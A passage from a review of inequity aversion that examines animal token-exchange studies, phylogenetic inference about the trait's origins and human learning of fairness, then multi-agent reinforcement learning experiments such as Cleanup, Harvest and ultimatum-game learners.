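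Kea, sociable parrots from New Zealand, are a useful test because they live in complex groups but have not been confirmed to cooperate in the wild. In *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017) trained four young males to hand back wooden tokens in exchange for peanut. The birds kept trading when a partner got food they liked better, and when the partner got peanut without trading. They traded less when they received nothing themselves, but the drop was about the same whether or not a rewarded partner was present.

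Four birds are too few to show that kea don't mind inequity. On average, the unrewarded kea abandoned 29 of 50 trials beside a rewarded partner and 24 when alone. The published test statistic implies that all four birds abandoned more trials beside a rewarded partner. By chance, four birds would all differ in the same direction 2 times in 16, so an exact version of this test could not have given a p-value below 0.125. Heaney and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports of kea hunting shearwater chicks together, so their classification as an uncooperative species is uncertain too.

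Some of the other negative results are weak evidence against inequity aversion. In token tests, orangutans, owl monkeys and marmosets also failed to react when an experimenter showed them better food and then gave them worse. If an animal accepts food even when it should be disappointed, it may also accept food when it minds the inequity. Male squirrel monkeys provide stronger evidence, because in pairs they refused food that was worse than they had been led to expect but didn't mind a partner's better reward.

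### Cleaner fish, marmosets and squirrel monkeys

Cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, called clients, and often work in pairs. They cooperate constantly with unrelated animals, including other species, so the hypothesis seems to predict a response to inequity. Nichola Raihani and colleagues found none in 2012. A defender could reply that a cleaner fish can't easily replace its mate and has another way to deal with a bad one. Males chase females that drive a client away by biting it.

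The same defence applies to marmosets, small monkeys in which parents and helpers raise the young together. *Different Responses to Reward Comparisons by Three Primate Species* (Freeman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013) tested marmosets, owl monkeys and squirrel monkeys, and none of the three responded to inequity. Brosnan had already suggested that animals which depend on each other to raise young should tolerate small inequities, because abandoning a breeding partner harms them more than occasionally getting less. This explanation is sensible, but it implies that marmosets should be most tolerant of their mates, and Radovanović and colleagues cite a later experiment in which male marmosets showed inequity aversion only with their mates.

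Squirrel monkeys had been the best example of a species without inequity aversion, since nearly 40 of them had shown no response to inequity when tested in pairs. In *Female squirrel monkeys’ (Saimiri boliviensis) responses to inequity in a group context*, Vale, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested two groups of six Bolivian females. They chose females because females form alliances in the wild and so might be the most likely to object to inequity. During hour-long sessions, the monkeys could fetch and trade tokens whenever they liked.

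The females refused 0.5% of rewards when all the monkeys got the same food, 9.5% when all the monkeys saw better food but got worse, and 17% when one monkey got worse food than the rest. Six monkeys accounted for the refusals. The totals suggest a response to inequity on top of disappointment. Inequity caused more refusals than disappointment when the monkey got the worst food and the others got the best, but disappointment caused more when the others got middling food.

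Vale and colleagues think frustration may lie behind both reactions. They suggest the group setting may have mattered, partly because a monkey saw far more good food going to others than it would in a pair. The food mattered too, since the earlier pairs had been offered middling food, which these females also rarely refused. They describe the link with cooperation as "more nuanced" than before. This understates the problem, because if squirrel monkeys count as evidence for the hypothesis when they don't respond, and also when they do because some females cooperate, their behaviour isn't testing it.

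### Inferring ancestry from a family tree

Biologists can test whether a trait is inherited or convergent by marking which living species have it on a family tree and working backwards. The simplest method, parsimony, prefers the history with the fewest evolutionary changes. Here are six primates, scored as supporters of the cooperation hypothesis would have scored them before the group test:

```
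                  ┌── human (yes)
             ┌────┤
         ┌───┤    └── chimpanzee (yes)
         │   └─────── orangutan (no)
ancestor ┤
         │   ┌─────── marmoset (no)
         └───┤    ┌── capuchin (yes)
             └────┤
                  └── squirrel monkey (no)
```

If we leave out the marmoset for now, the conserved and convergent histories each need two changes to explain the result. If the common ancestor had inequity aversion, orangutans and squirrel monkeys each lost it. If the ancestor lacked it, it evolved once in the line leading to humans and chimpanzees and once in capuchins.

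Adding the marmoset breaks the tie. An ancestor with the trait now requires three losses, while an ancestor without it still requires only two gains. Convergence is therefore simpler by one change, but only if gains and losses are equally likely. Complex abilities are often easier to lose than to gain. If each gain counts as two losses, inheritance totals 3 and convergence totals 4, which makes inheritance the simpler explanation.

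The tree also contains few independent cases. Humans and chimpanzees both cooperate and both appear under "yes", but they may have inherited both traits from a common ancestor. If convergence is right, the evidence linking cooperation to inequity aversion comes from two events in this tree rather than from six separate species.

### When laboratories disagree about one species

Each species on the tree has a single score, but the evidence often doesn't provide one. Token experiments with capuchins have divided evenly between positive and negative results, and chimpanzees have responded in some laboratories but not in others. Changing the scores changes the answer:

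| Scoring | Changes if the ancestor had the trait | Changes if it lacked the trait |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 3 | 2 |
| Squirrel monkeys respond | 2 | 2 |
| Chimpanzees don't respond | 4 | 2 |
| Only humans respond | 3 | 1 |

The last row matters most because if neither chimpanzees nor capuchins have the trait, then within this tree it evolved only in humans, and there is no convergence among the animals to explain.

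If capuchins respond to inequity in Atlanta but not in Rome, something about the procedure, the feeding or the individual monkeys can change the result as much as a difference between species can. A gap between capuchins in one laboratory and kea in another could have the same cause. Averaging the laboratories' results wouldn't solve this problem. To compare species reliably, researchers would have to test them with the same procedure and find that the results vary less within species than between them.

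If bonobos respond to inequity and chimpanzees don't, convergence and shared ancestry each require two evolutionary changes. Humans and bonobos could have gained the trait separately, or the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos could have gained it and chimpanzees later lost it. The evolutionary tree therefore doesn't clearly support Radovanović and colleagues' argument that this pattern favours convergence.

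### A hypothesis built from its own evidence

The evidence for the cooperation hypothesis also comes largely from the species that inspired it, which weakens its support. Suppose two species respond to inequity and two don't, and researchers consider ten features that might separate them, such as brain size, group living and cooperation. If each species had a 50% chance of having each feature, independently of the others, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching the results exactly, and the chance that at least one of the ten would match is about 48%. A match is therefore weak evidence until researchers test new species.

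This objection is only partly fair. Fehr and Schmidt had connected inequity aversion with cooperation in people in 1999, and Brosnan had suggested the connection in animals by 2006, before most of these species had been tested. But the results from species tested later are mixed. Wolves and owl monkeys fit the hypothesis, and so do kea, though only four birds were tested. Cleaner fish and marmosets fit only if we add that some cooperators would lose too much by leaving their partners. Researchers also have to judge how cooperative each species is, and they could settle doubtful cases in favour of the hypothesis if they already know how the animals responded.

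Comparing animals within a species avoids some of these difficulties. *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion* compared dog breeds and found no evidence that the two were related. A stronger test would be to record how cooperative a range of untested species are, and how easily they can change partners, before measuring their responses to inequity.

### Children and culture

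Human children provide the best evidence about learning. From about the age of one, they pay attention to how rewards are divided. In 2015 Peter Blake and colleagues reported that, by middle childhood, children in all seven societies they tested would give up treats to avoid getting less than a partner. Older children also gave up treats to avoid getting more in only three of the societies, Canada, Uganda and the United States.

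Aversion to getting less appears in all seven societies studied, so it could be inherited, but every child also has plenty of chances to learn that getting less is bad. Aversion to getting more is harder to explain without culture, and it is rare in other animals. *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* (Brosnan, 2023) describes the evidence for it in apes as limited.

Adults can learn inequity aversion quickly. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, had 200 people play the ultimatum game as responders, then make decisions for another player, the "Teacher". After each decision, they learned whether the Teacher would have accepted the offer. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only offers that gave the Teacher less than the proposer. For the other half, the Teacher rejected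 unequal offers whether they gave the Teacher less or more. Finally, everyone played for themselves again.

People with the stricter Teacher became more likely to refuse offers in their own favour. Their refusals rose by about 10 percentage points more than the other group's when they were offered 70 cents out of a dollar, and by 15 points more at 90 cents. Refusals of low offers rose in both groups, but both Teachers disliked low offers, so the experiment had no comparison group for that effect. Some of the same researchers had found earlier that people could also learn to refuse low offers.

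Participants learned to refuse 90 cents because the other player would get 10. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, where β measures dislike of being ahead, accepting is worth 90 − 80β, so refusing makes sense only if β is above 1.125, beyond the limit that Fehr and Schmidt considered plausible. The participants may have learned what counts as an acceptable division instead of acquiring a stronger private dislike of being ahead. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model in which people inferred the Teacher's attitude to each kind of inequality fitted their choices better than one in which they learned a separate response to each offer.

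Nobody has shown that animals pick up inequity aversion from each other in this way, but experience does seem to affect their responses. Chimpanzees that had lived together for longer were less likely to refuse unequal rewards, and squirrel monkeys raised by their mothers rejected more food than those raised by people. Both comparisons involve few animals. The difference between the squirrel monkeys might also have nothing to do with fairness, since those raised by people may just be more willing to take whatever people offer.

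### Levelling

Animals can also limit inequality without refusing food. In 2026 Danai Papageorgiou and colleagues, including Brosnan, reviewed "levelling", behaviour by less powerful animals that reduces differences in power. The term comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's work on hunter-gatherers, who use ridicule, disobedience and expulsion to restrain would-be leaders.

Humboldt University's *How Animals Reduce Inequality Within Groups* describes some of the review's examples. When dominant male vulturine guineafowl monopolise a patch of food, the excluded birds may walk away, and the males follow. Dwarf mongooses withhold grooming, and weaker hyenas, chimpanzees and mandrills form coalitions against stronger ones. The review also covers invertebrates.

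These examples are more relevant to social life than trading a token for a slice of cucumber, and they suggest that similar ways of restraining powerful animals have appeared in very different species. But a guineafowl that can't reach the food has a good reason to leave whether or not it minds that another bird is eating. Levelling can therefore make outcomes more equal even if the animals don't care how their share compares with others'. The review is also theoretical, and the team hasn't yet tested its predictions about when levelling should occur.

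An animal society's level of inequality may be quite flexible. *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* describes a population of Kenyan baboons that became more tolerant after many of its members died, perhaps because the most competitive animals were among the dead. However, ancestry may limit this flexibility, since macaque species differ in whole sets of behaviours related to inequality.

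### Which explanation fits best

The idea that animals judge rewards against their expectations explains more of the results than any alternative. It explains why crows refused with no partner present, why squirrel monkeys objected to disappointment as well as inequity, and why a partner's better reward made no difference in the pooled analysis beyond the presence of better food. It doesn't explain why Talbot's capuchins refused more often when a partner actually received the better food, or why the bonobos did so even when a machine delivered it. The support for this explanation is moderate, and some species may well also respond to a partner's reward.

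Learning is the best-supported explanation for the human aversion to getting more than others, because the aversion varies between societies and people can acquire it in a single experiment. Learning remains largely untested as an explanation for animals' refusals.

It is plausible that inequity aversion evolved separately in cooperative species, but the evidence is weak. There are few independent cases, and several depend on disputed results or added exceptions. There is even less evidence that monkeys and apes inherited a specific dislike of inequity from their common ancestor, although weighting evolutionary gains and losses of the trait differently could reverse that ranking. Convergence would become a serious possibility if capuchins or bonobos were shown to compare their rewards with a partner's, but researchers have not yet firmly established the trait in any animal except humans.

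## Learning agents given inequity aversion, from 2018

Researchers have to infer from an animal's behaviour whether it compares its reward with a partner's, but they can program a reinforcement learner to make this comparison and observe how its behaviour changes. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues did this at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. They turned the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties into an intrinsic reward, a term inside the agent that is added to the reward from the game, and tested whether it helped groups of learners cooperate.

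### Cleanup and Harvest

Both main games put five agents in a small grid world. Each agent sees only the area around itself and gets 1 point for every apple it picks. The games differ in what makes the apples grow.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each round starts just above that level, so no agent can earn points until at least one starts cleaning. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field while the others clean.

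Harvest requires restraint instead of work. On each step, an apple grows back in an empty spot with a probability of 5% if at least three apples are nearby, 2% if two are and 0.5% if one is. If none are, no apple grows back there. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a point but leaves the patch empty for the rest of the round, which lasts 1,000 steps.

In both games, the agents can also fine each other with a beam. If the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50. If it misses, neither loses any points.

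Hughes and colleagues checked that these were social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by taking away their ability to clean. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of defectors, but in some situations an individual did better by defecting.

### Comparing rewards over time

The original Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs. In a game with 1,000 steps, the agents pick their apples at different moments, and an agent that has just picked one isn't really ahead of a neighbour that will pick one a second later. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent j a smoothed trace, e, which is a running total of its rewards, r, in which older rewards gradually fade:

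e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here t is the current step and γλ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the old rewards fade. Every agent can see the traces of all the others. With N agents, the reward that agent i learns from is

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents. (The 2018 paper has a wrong subscript in the last term, which Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, print correctly.) As in the original model, α is the aversion to getting less and β the aversion to getting more.

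Suppose γλ is 0.9. Agents A, B and C each have a trace of 10 and pick an apple, so their traces stay at 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Agents D and E have earned nothing lately and have traces of 0. A is level with B and C but 10 ahead of both D and E. If A has a β of 0.05 and an α of 0, its penalty is 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25, so it learns from a reward of 0.75 instead of 1.

Now suppose D has an α of 5 and no β. It is 10 behind three agents, so its penalty is 5/4 × 30 = 37.5, even though it did nothing on this step. If D had fined A, using the beam would have taken a point from D, leaving its trace at −1, and A's trace would have dropped to −40. D would then be 11 behind B and C and 1 behind E, for a penalty of 5/4 × 23 = 28.75. With the lost point included, its reward would be −29.75 instead of −37.5. An agent with a large α can therefore gain by fining whoever is ahead, even though the formula has no term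 for punishment.

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these two weights, 5 and 0.05. The weights aren't directly comparable to the human averages of roughly 0.5 and 0.3, because the agents incur the penalty again on every step while the gap lasts.

### Which penalty solved which game

Purely selfish agents failed in both games. The two kinds of inequity aversion each solved one:

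| | Aversion to getting more | Aversion to getting less |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, if most agents have it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

In Cleanup, when all five agents were averse to getting more than others, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than selfish agents did. They didn't rely on fines. Aversion to getting less didn't help, probably because fining a free rider makes it poorer but doesn't clean the river or make cleaning more attractive.

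In Harvest, a single agent averse to getting less than others could keep the whole group from stripping the apple patches by fining agents that took too much. The agents ate many more apples, but fines used up much of the gain because each one destroys 51 points. Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" and note that people also waste a lot on punishment in similar experiments.

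As in the Fehr–Schmidt model, this aversion is useful because the agents can punish each other. Without the beam, an agent that dislikes being behind could narrow the gap only by picking apples faster, which ruins the patches. Most of the animals in the accept/reject tasks had no comparable way to punish a partner, so the Harvest result doesn't show that refusing cucumber would benefit a capuchin.

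Hughes and colleagues also ran simple two-player tests of whether the agents would make a sacrifice. In one, an agent with all the apples could press a button that sent its uneaten ones to the other player. Selfish agents didn't press it, but agents averse to getting more than others did, although they could only lose apples by doing so. In another, an agent with fewer apples could destroy the other's remaining ones. Agents averse to getting less than others did this, although they gained nothing material from it. McAuliffe's capuchins had made neither kind of sacrifice.

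### Why the penalties worked

Reinforcement learners have trouble connecting an action with a consequence that comes much later. An agent that overharvests is rewarded at once, while the shortage comes hundreds of steps later and depends on what all five agents did in between. The inequity penalties turn this distant loss for the group into an immediate loss for an individual. In Cleanup, an agent that pulls ahead starts losing reward immediately. It soon learns by trial and error that cleaning reduces the loss, because the others then have more apples. In Harvest, agents are fined while they are overharvesting.

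The researchers tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. The benefit disappeared in both games, although the agents still received penalties for the same inequalities. This is good evidence that the timing of the penalty matters as well as its size.

An appendix to the paper adds a simple model of the short term, in which a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. If everyone else cooperates, a defector averse to getting more than others receives d − β(d − c), which is less than c only if β is above 1. A β of 0.05 is far below that, but the penalty for each apple repeats and adds up. With γλ at 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the agent's trace on the first step, 0.9 on the next, then 0.81, for an eventual total of 10. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses about 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for each apple. If γλ were above 0.95, the total penalty would exceed 1, and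 picking an apple while ahead of everyone would be a net loss.

### Agents that free riders can exploit

Hughes and colleagues compare the aversion to getting more than others with guilt, and they admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". An agent with only this aversion loses no reward when it falls behind. If a selfish agent stays in the field and eats while the others clean, the formula gives the cleaners no reason to stop or to fine it. This is why groups succeeded at Cleanup only when nearly all their agents had the aversion.

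They acknowledge two other weaknesses. The designer has to decide how many agents of each kind to put in a group, and the right mixture depends on the game. The formula also includes only what agents have earned so far, not what they are about to earn. This second weakness mattered in later experiments.

### Later methods and how they compare

Several groups have since used inequity-averse agents as a baseline for methods of their own.

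Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, changed how agents learn, not their rewards. Each agent estimates its own expected return and the group's average. It then computes a gradient for each, which is the direction in which to adjust its policy to increase that quantity. If the two gradients conflict, the agent follows the one for the lower quantity, after removing the part that would reduce the other. For example, if the individual gradient is (1, 0) and the group gradient is (−1, 1), an agent earning less than average would move in the direction (0.5, 0.5). A small step that way raises its own return and leaves the group's about the same. An agent earning more than average instead moves to raise the group's return without lowering its own. Kim and Sycara prove that all the agents' returns converge if such conflicts keep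 recurring, but acknowledge that this condition may not hold in practice.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper that only appeared online in July 2026, combined fairness with altruism. Their agents maximise

U = (a · x^ρ + (1 − a) · y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where x is the agent's own future reward, y is the other agent's and a is the weight on its own. When ρ is 1, only the weighted total matters, and lower values of ρ make an even division more important. The settings for Cleanup were a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If two agents are dividing 10 points, an even split is then worth 5 to either of them. Getting 8 while the other gets 2 is worth about 3.2, but getting 2 while the other gets 8 is worth about 5.5. So these agents would rather get the smaller share than split evenly, which makes them very generous but not really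 inequity-averse. When the researchers varied the two settings separately, more altruism led to more cleaning, while a stronger preference for fairness mainly made the agents share the work and the rewards more evenly.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, dropped the assumption that agents can see each other's rewards. Each of their agents learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the same predictions to what it sees the others do to judge how well they are doing. The version in the table below also estimates the rewards each agent is about to receive, so an agent that has just cleaned the river isn't judged to be badly off when apples are about to grow for it.

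| Study and measure | Game | Selfish agents | Inequity aversion | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sycara: inequality (Gini coefficient, 0 = equal) | Cleanup | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.223 |
| | Harvest | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| Wei and colleagues: group reward per step | Cleanup | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| | Harvest | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Mohamed and colleagues: group reward per round | Cleanup | 248 | 964 | 1,353 |
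| | Harvest | 211 | −1,935 | 271 |

Inequity aversion did much worse in these comparisons than in 2018. It clearly raised the group's reward in only one of the four that measured it. The set-up may explain some of this. Kim and Sycara's inequity-averse agents failed to learn Cleanup, but the formula in their paper compares raw rewards without the smoothed traces, which may have put those agents at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues used only two agents, and in their main Cleanup test the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs with their new method and in two of ten with inequity aversion. Their Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so it gives little indication of how reliable the difference is. Researchers also tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with.

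The result of −1,935 in Harvest is harder to dismiss. Only fines can push a group's total that far below zero. All seven agents had the same preferences, so each had a reason to fine any agent that got ahead. The average comes from eight runs that varied widely (the 95% interval is plus or minus 4,576), so a few very bad runs may account for most of the loss. Even so, this preference is a risky way to protect the orchard, because it can lead agents to keep fining each other.

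Mohamed and colleagues had better results in Cleanup, where the Hughes version of inequity aversion nearly quadrupled the selfish agents' total. Their own version did better still, and each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The poorest agent earned 252 points, compared with 96 under the Hughes version. Agents simply rewarded when the others did well produced slightly more in total (1,530), but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

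The improvement over the Hughes version probably comes from looking ahead, not from guessing the others' rewards. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for having more than others, the agents stopped eating, because any apple gave them more than whoever was cleaning. Looking ahead corrects this mistake, but it requires a good view of the map. When the agents could see only the area around them, the improved version of inequity aversion failed too.

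### Deciding what should be equal

All these games give every agent the same abilities and the same reward for an apple. Demir and colleagues examined what happens when the agents differ. They describe two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays the other, the betrayer gets five years and the victim gets three. A formula that compares sentences would treat the victim as better off.

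They found a similar problem in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where half earned 0.5 points per apple and half earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners were always behind and eventually stopped moving while the high earners collected the apples. With a related method that aims for equal rewards, the low earners appeared to target the high earners and temporarily knock them out of the game, because this narrowed the gap. Demir and colleagues got better cooperation by scaling each agent's trace between its own lowest and highest values so far. Their version also let agents rely on local information and gave some agents stronger penalties than others.

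*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness differently. Its agents maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's returns, so going from 1 apple to 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. In Cleanup with seven agents, this produced about 120 apples per round. Agents that maximised the plain total produced about 40. Only two of them learned to pick apples, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

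These results suggest that fairness can increase total output. They also show how much the definition of fairness matters. Equal rewards, equal progress relative to one's own potential and equal proportional gains are all reasonable standards, and in each case the researchers chose the standard before the agents learned anything.

### An ultimatum game with adjustable fairness

The effect of a fairness reward is easier to see in a much simpler experiment. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had two learners play the ultimatum game repeatedly. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the money, and the responder chose one of the same three figures as the lowest offer it would accept. Each learner kept two estimates of each action's value, one for money and one for fairness, and chose actions by a weighted average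 of the two. The fairness estimate rose whenever both players ended up with the same amount.

With no weight on fairness, the proposer already made the even offer about 85% of the time, and this rose to nearly 100% as the researchers increased the weight. The 85% figure depends on what the players can remember. When the proposer was rewarded only for money and remembered only its own last offer, and the responder gave fairness little or no weight, both settled on the 30% offer. When the responder gave fairness enough weight, the proposer made the even offer nearly 100% of the time, although it was still rewarded only for money.

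When both players valued fairness, the responder behaved less predictably. With a moderate weight on fairness, it became more willing to accept 30%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as forgiving. The proposer almost always offered half by then, so a low threshold reduced the responder's payoff very little and avoided the occasional failed deal. At a higher weight, the responder went back to insisting on half. When only fairness counted, it had no clear preference and often demanded 80%. The deal then failed and both players got nothing, which the program rewarded as a fair result.

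### What the designers supplied

Inequity-averse agents learn much of their behavior, such as cleaning the river and fining agents that overharvest, without being programmed to do it. But Hughes and colleagues programmed in the comparison between rewards, let every agent see the others' traces and picked the weights that worked best. In the later methods, designers change the comparison or move it to a different part of the learning process, but they still supply it. The 2018 agents therefore have, by construction, the preference based on comparison that is so hard to establish in animals. Their success shows that such a preference can be useful, but it is not evidence that a learner without one would acquire it.

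A trait that benefits the group might still not spread if agents had to compete. In Cleanup, an aversion to getting more than others helps a group in which nearly everyone has it, but a selfish agent among them could do better than its neighbours by leaving them to clean. In Harvest, an agent that fines others loses reward for each hit, while all the others benefit from the apples it saves. For this to be a case of convergence, inequity aversion would have to benefit the individuals that have it, and the 2018 experiments didn't test that. Hughes and colleagues left open whether simulated evolution could produce it.

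## Learning agents left to find fairness for themselves

Some of the DeepMind researchers who built a dislike of inequality into their agents had published two studies of agents without it the year before. These agents tried only to increase their own rewards, so any fairness had to come from the learning process or from the game.

### Selfish learners and scarce apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two learning agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple was worth 1 point and grew back after a fixed delay. The players could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player from the game for a while. Hits didn't change either player's score, so the only reason to fire was to keep the other player from taking apples.

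When apples grew back quickly, the learners mostly left each other alone. They fired at each other much more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey. Every wolf near the catch got the same reward, which was larger if both were there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint catch was larger. They did not learn to share equally, because the rules of the game already made the shares equal.

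More capable learners, those with larger neural networks, were more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. Learners that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied larger groups in a game much like Harvest, except that the beam removed its target for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. At first the agents wandered at random and found plenty of apples. After about 900 rounds, they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map partway through each round. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random.

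The harvest recovered from about round 1,500 because the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, not because they had agreed to hold back. This left fewer of them picking apples at any one time, which let the trees recover. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, although the group did best when seven of its members did not use it.

### Walls and inequality

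In another version, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside. The others stripped most of the remaining map and collected fewer apples than it did.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all the agents the beam and varied the walls. Rewards were much more unequal when each region had a single entrance than when it had several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up when one region was richer than the rest.

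The agents had the same abilities and the same selfish reward on every map. They ended up roughly equal on the open maps but unequal on the closed ones, because only the closed maps let an agent keep the others out. The equal outcomes belong on the lowest rung of the four-rung ladder, though an observer who saw only the open maps might have credited the agents with a sense of fairness.

### Evolving a reward

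Hughes and colleagues left open whether simulated evolution could produce inequity aversion. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) came close to testing this in Cleanup and Harvest in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They gave each agent a second, very small neural network, the reward network, which took in the recent rewards of all five players and produced an extra reward for the agent to learn from. Older rewards faded over time, as in Hughes and colleagues' formula.

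The agents learned within their lifetimes, while evolution slowly altered the reward networks by copying the more successful ones with small random changes. The researchers varied whether each agent had its own reward network, whose success depended on that agent's score, or all five players in a round shared one, whose success depended on the group's total. They also varied whether the players in a round were selected at random or grouped with similarly cooperative agents.

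| Reward network | Players in a round | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 points | About 400 points |
| None | Similarly cooperative | No improvement | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| One per agent | Similarly cooperative | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Shared by the group | Random | Large improvement | Large improvement |

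The third row matters most for convergence. When reward networks competed on the scores of individual agents and partners were random, evolution produced mostly selfish agents, as evolutionary theory predicts, because free riders can exploit an agent that cleans.

Sorting the agents removed much of this disadvantage, since an agent that cleaned would meet others that did too. This gives some support to the idea behind the cooperation hypothesis, that concern for others is an advantage when cooperators can find each other. But here the researchers chose the agents' partners for them, based on the time each agent had spent cleaning in Cleanup and how far its score fell below the average in Harvest.

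The shared networks did as well as the hand-built inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, but under very favourable conditions. All five players in a round had the same reward network, so a player with a selfish network could never exploit four with generous ones. Selecting networks by the group's total also directly favoured those that helped the group. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared network could represent a cultural norm that spreads because groups with it prosper. This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on competition between groups, which the cooperation hypothesis does not.

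### Whether the evolved rewards resemble inequity aversion

The best networks had different weights in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two internal units had almost no effect on the output, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units affected the output, in opposite directions. The researchers think this more complex reward may have helped keep other agents from taking too many apples.

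Neither network looks much like the Fehr–Schmidt formula. To measure a gap between agents' rewards, a network has to subtract one from another, so it needs both positive and negative input weights. The evolved input weights tended to be positive, so the networks seem to have added up the agents' rewards instead of comparing them. This is an inference from a brief description of the weights. Changing one agent's rewards while holding the total constant would test it directly.

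The outcomes don't suggest a strong preference for equality either. Rewards were very equal in Harvest, but in Cleanup they were less equal and less stable even when the group was doing well. A group can clean the river efficiently with two agents that specialize in cleaning and three that eat, and selection for total reward doesn't favor a more equal split. So evolution produced something useful for cooperation, but it looks more like generosity in Cleanup and restraint of overharvesting in Harvest than a general dislike of inequality.

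### Even splits without a fairness reward

Selfish learners reach equal divisions in the ultimatum game. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two players took turns as proposer and responder for 100 million rounds. Their only reward was the money they received. The possible offers and acceptance thresholds were 30%, 50% and 80%, as in the later experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

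They learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Here the situation, s, is what both players did in the previous round. After taking action a and receiving a payoff r, a player updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + k · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new situation is s′, and the term with "max" is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate, k, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. (It is usually written α, but here α already stands for the dislike of getting less.) The discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. The rule does not refer to the other player's payoff.

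Even splits were common only when the players had both a long memory and long foresight:

| | Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to forget (k = 0.1) | Low offers, which responders accept | Mostly even splits |
| Quick to forget (k = 0.9) | Responders accept anything and offers vary | An unstable mixture of low and even offers |

Refusing a low offer can benefit a responder that gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose the responder keeps the same role and can accept 0.3 in every round. With γ at 0.9, this is worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + ... = 3. If it refuses once and the proposer then offers 0.5 in every later round, the responder gets nothing now but 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the later rounds. Refusing would still be worth more than accepting if it took four refusals to get the higher offer. With γ at 0.1, accepting is worth 0.33 and refusing once only 0.06.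 The two options are worth the same when γ is 0.6.

The responder occasionally tries a higher threshold at random, without making this calculation, and the update rule strengthens that choice if better offers follow. The proposer learns that an even offer brings 0.5 and a refused one brings nothing. A long memory helps because a player that quickly forgets what happened after a refusal can't learn from it.

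Zheng and colleagues traced the process in two stages. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the players abandoned very generous offers and combinations in which the deal failed. That left low offers with low thresholds, even offers with even thresholds, and even offers with low thresholds. Even offers with low thresholds didn't last, because the proposer discovered that the responder would accept less. Some pairs moved from low offers to an even split when the responder held out for more and the proposer gave in. In other pairs the proposer didn't give in, and the responder went back to accepting 30%.

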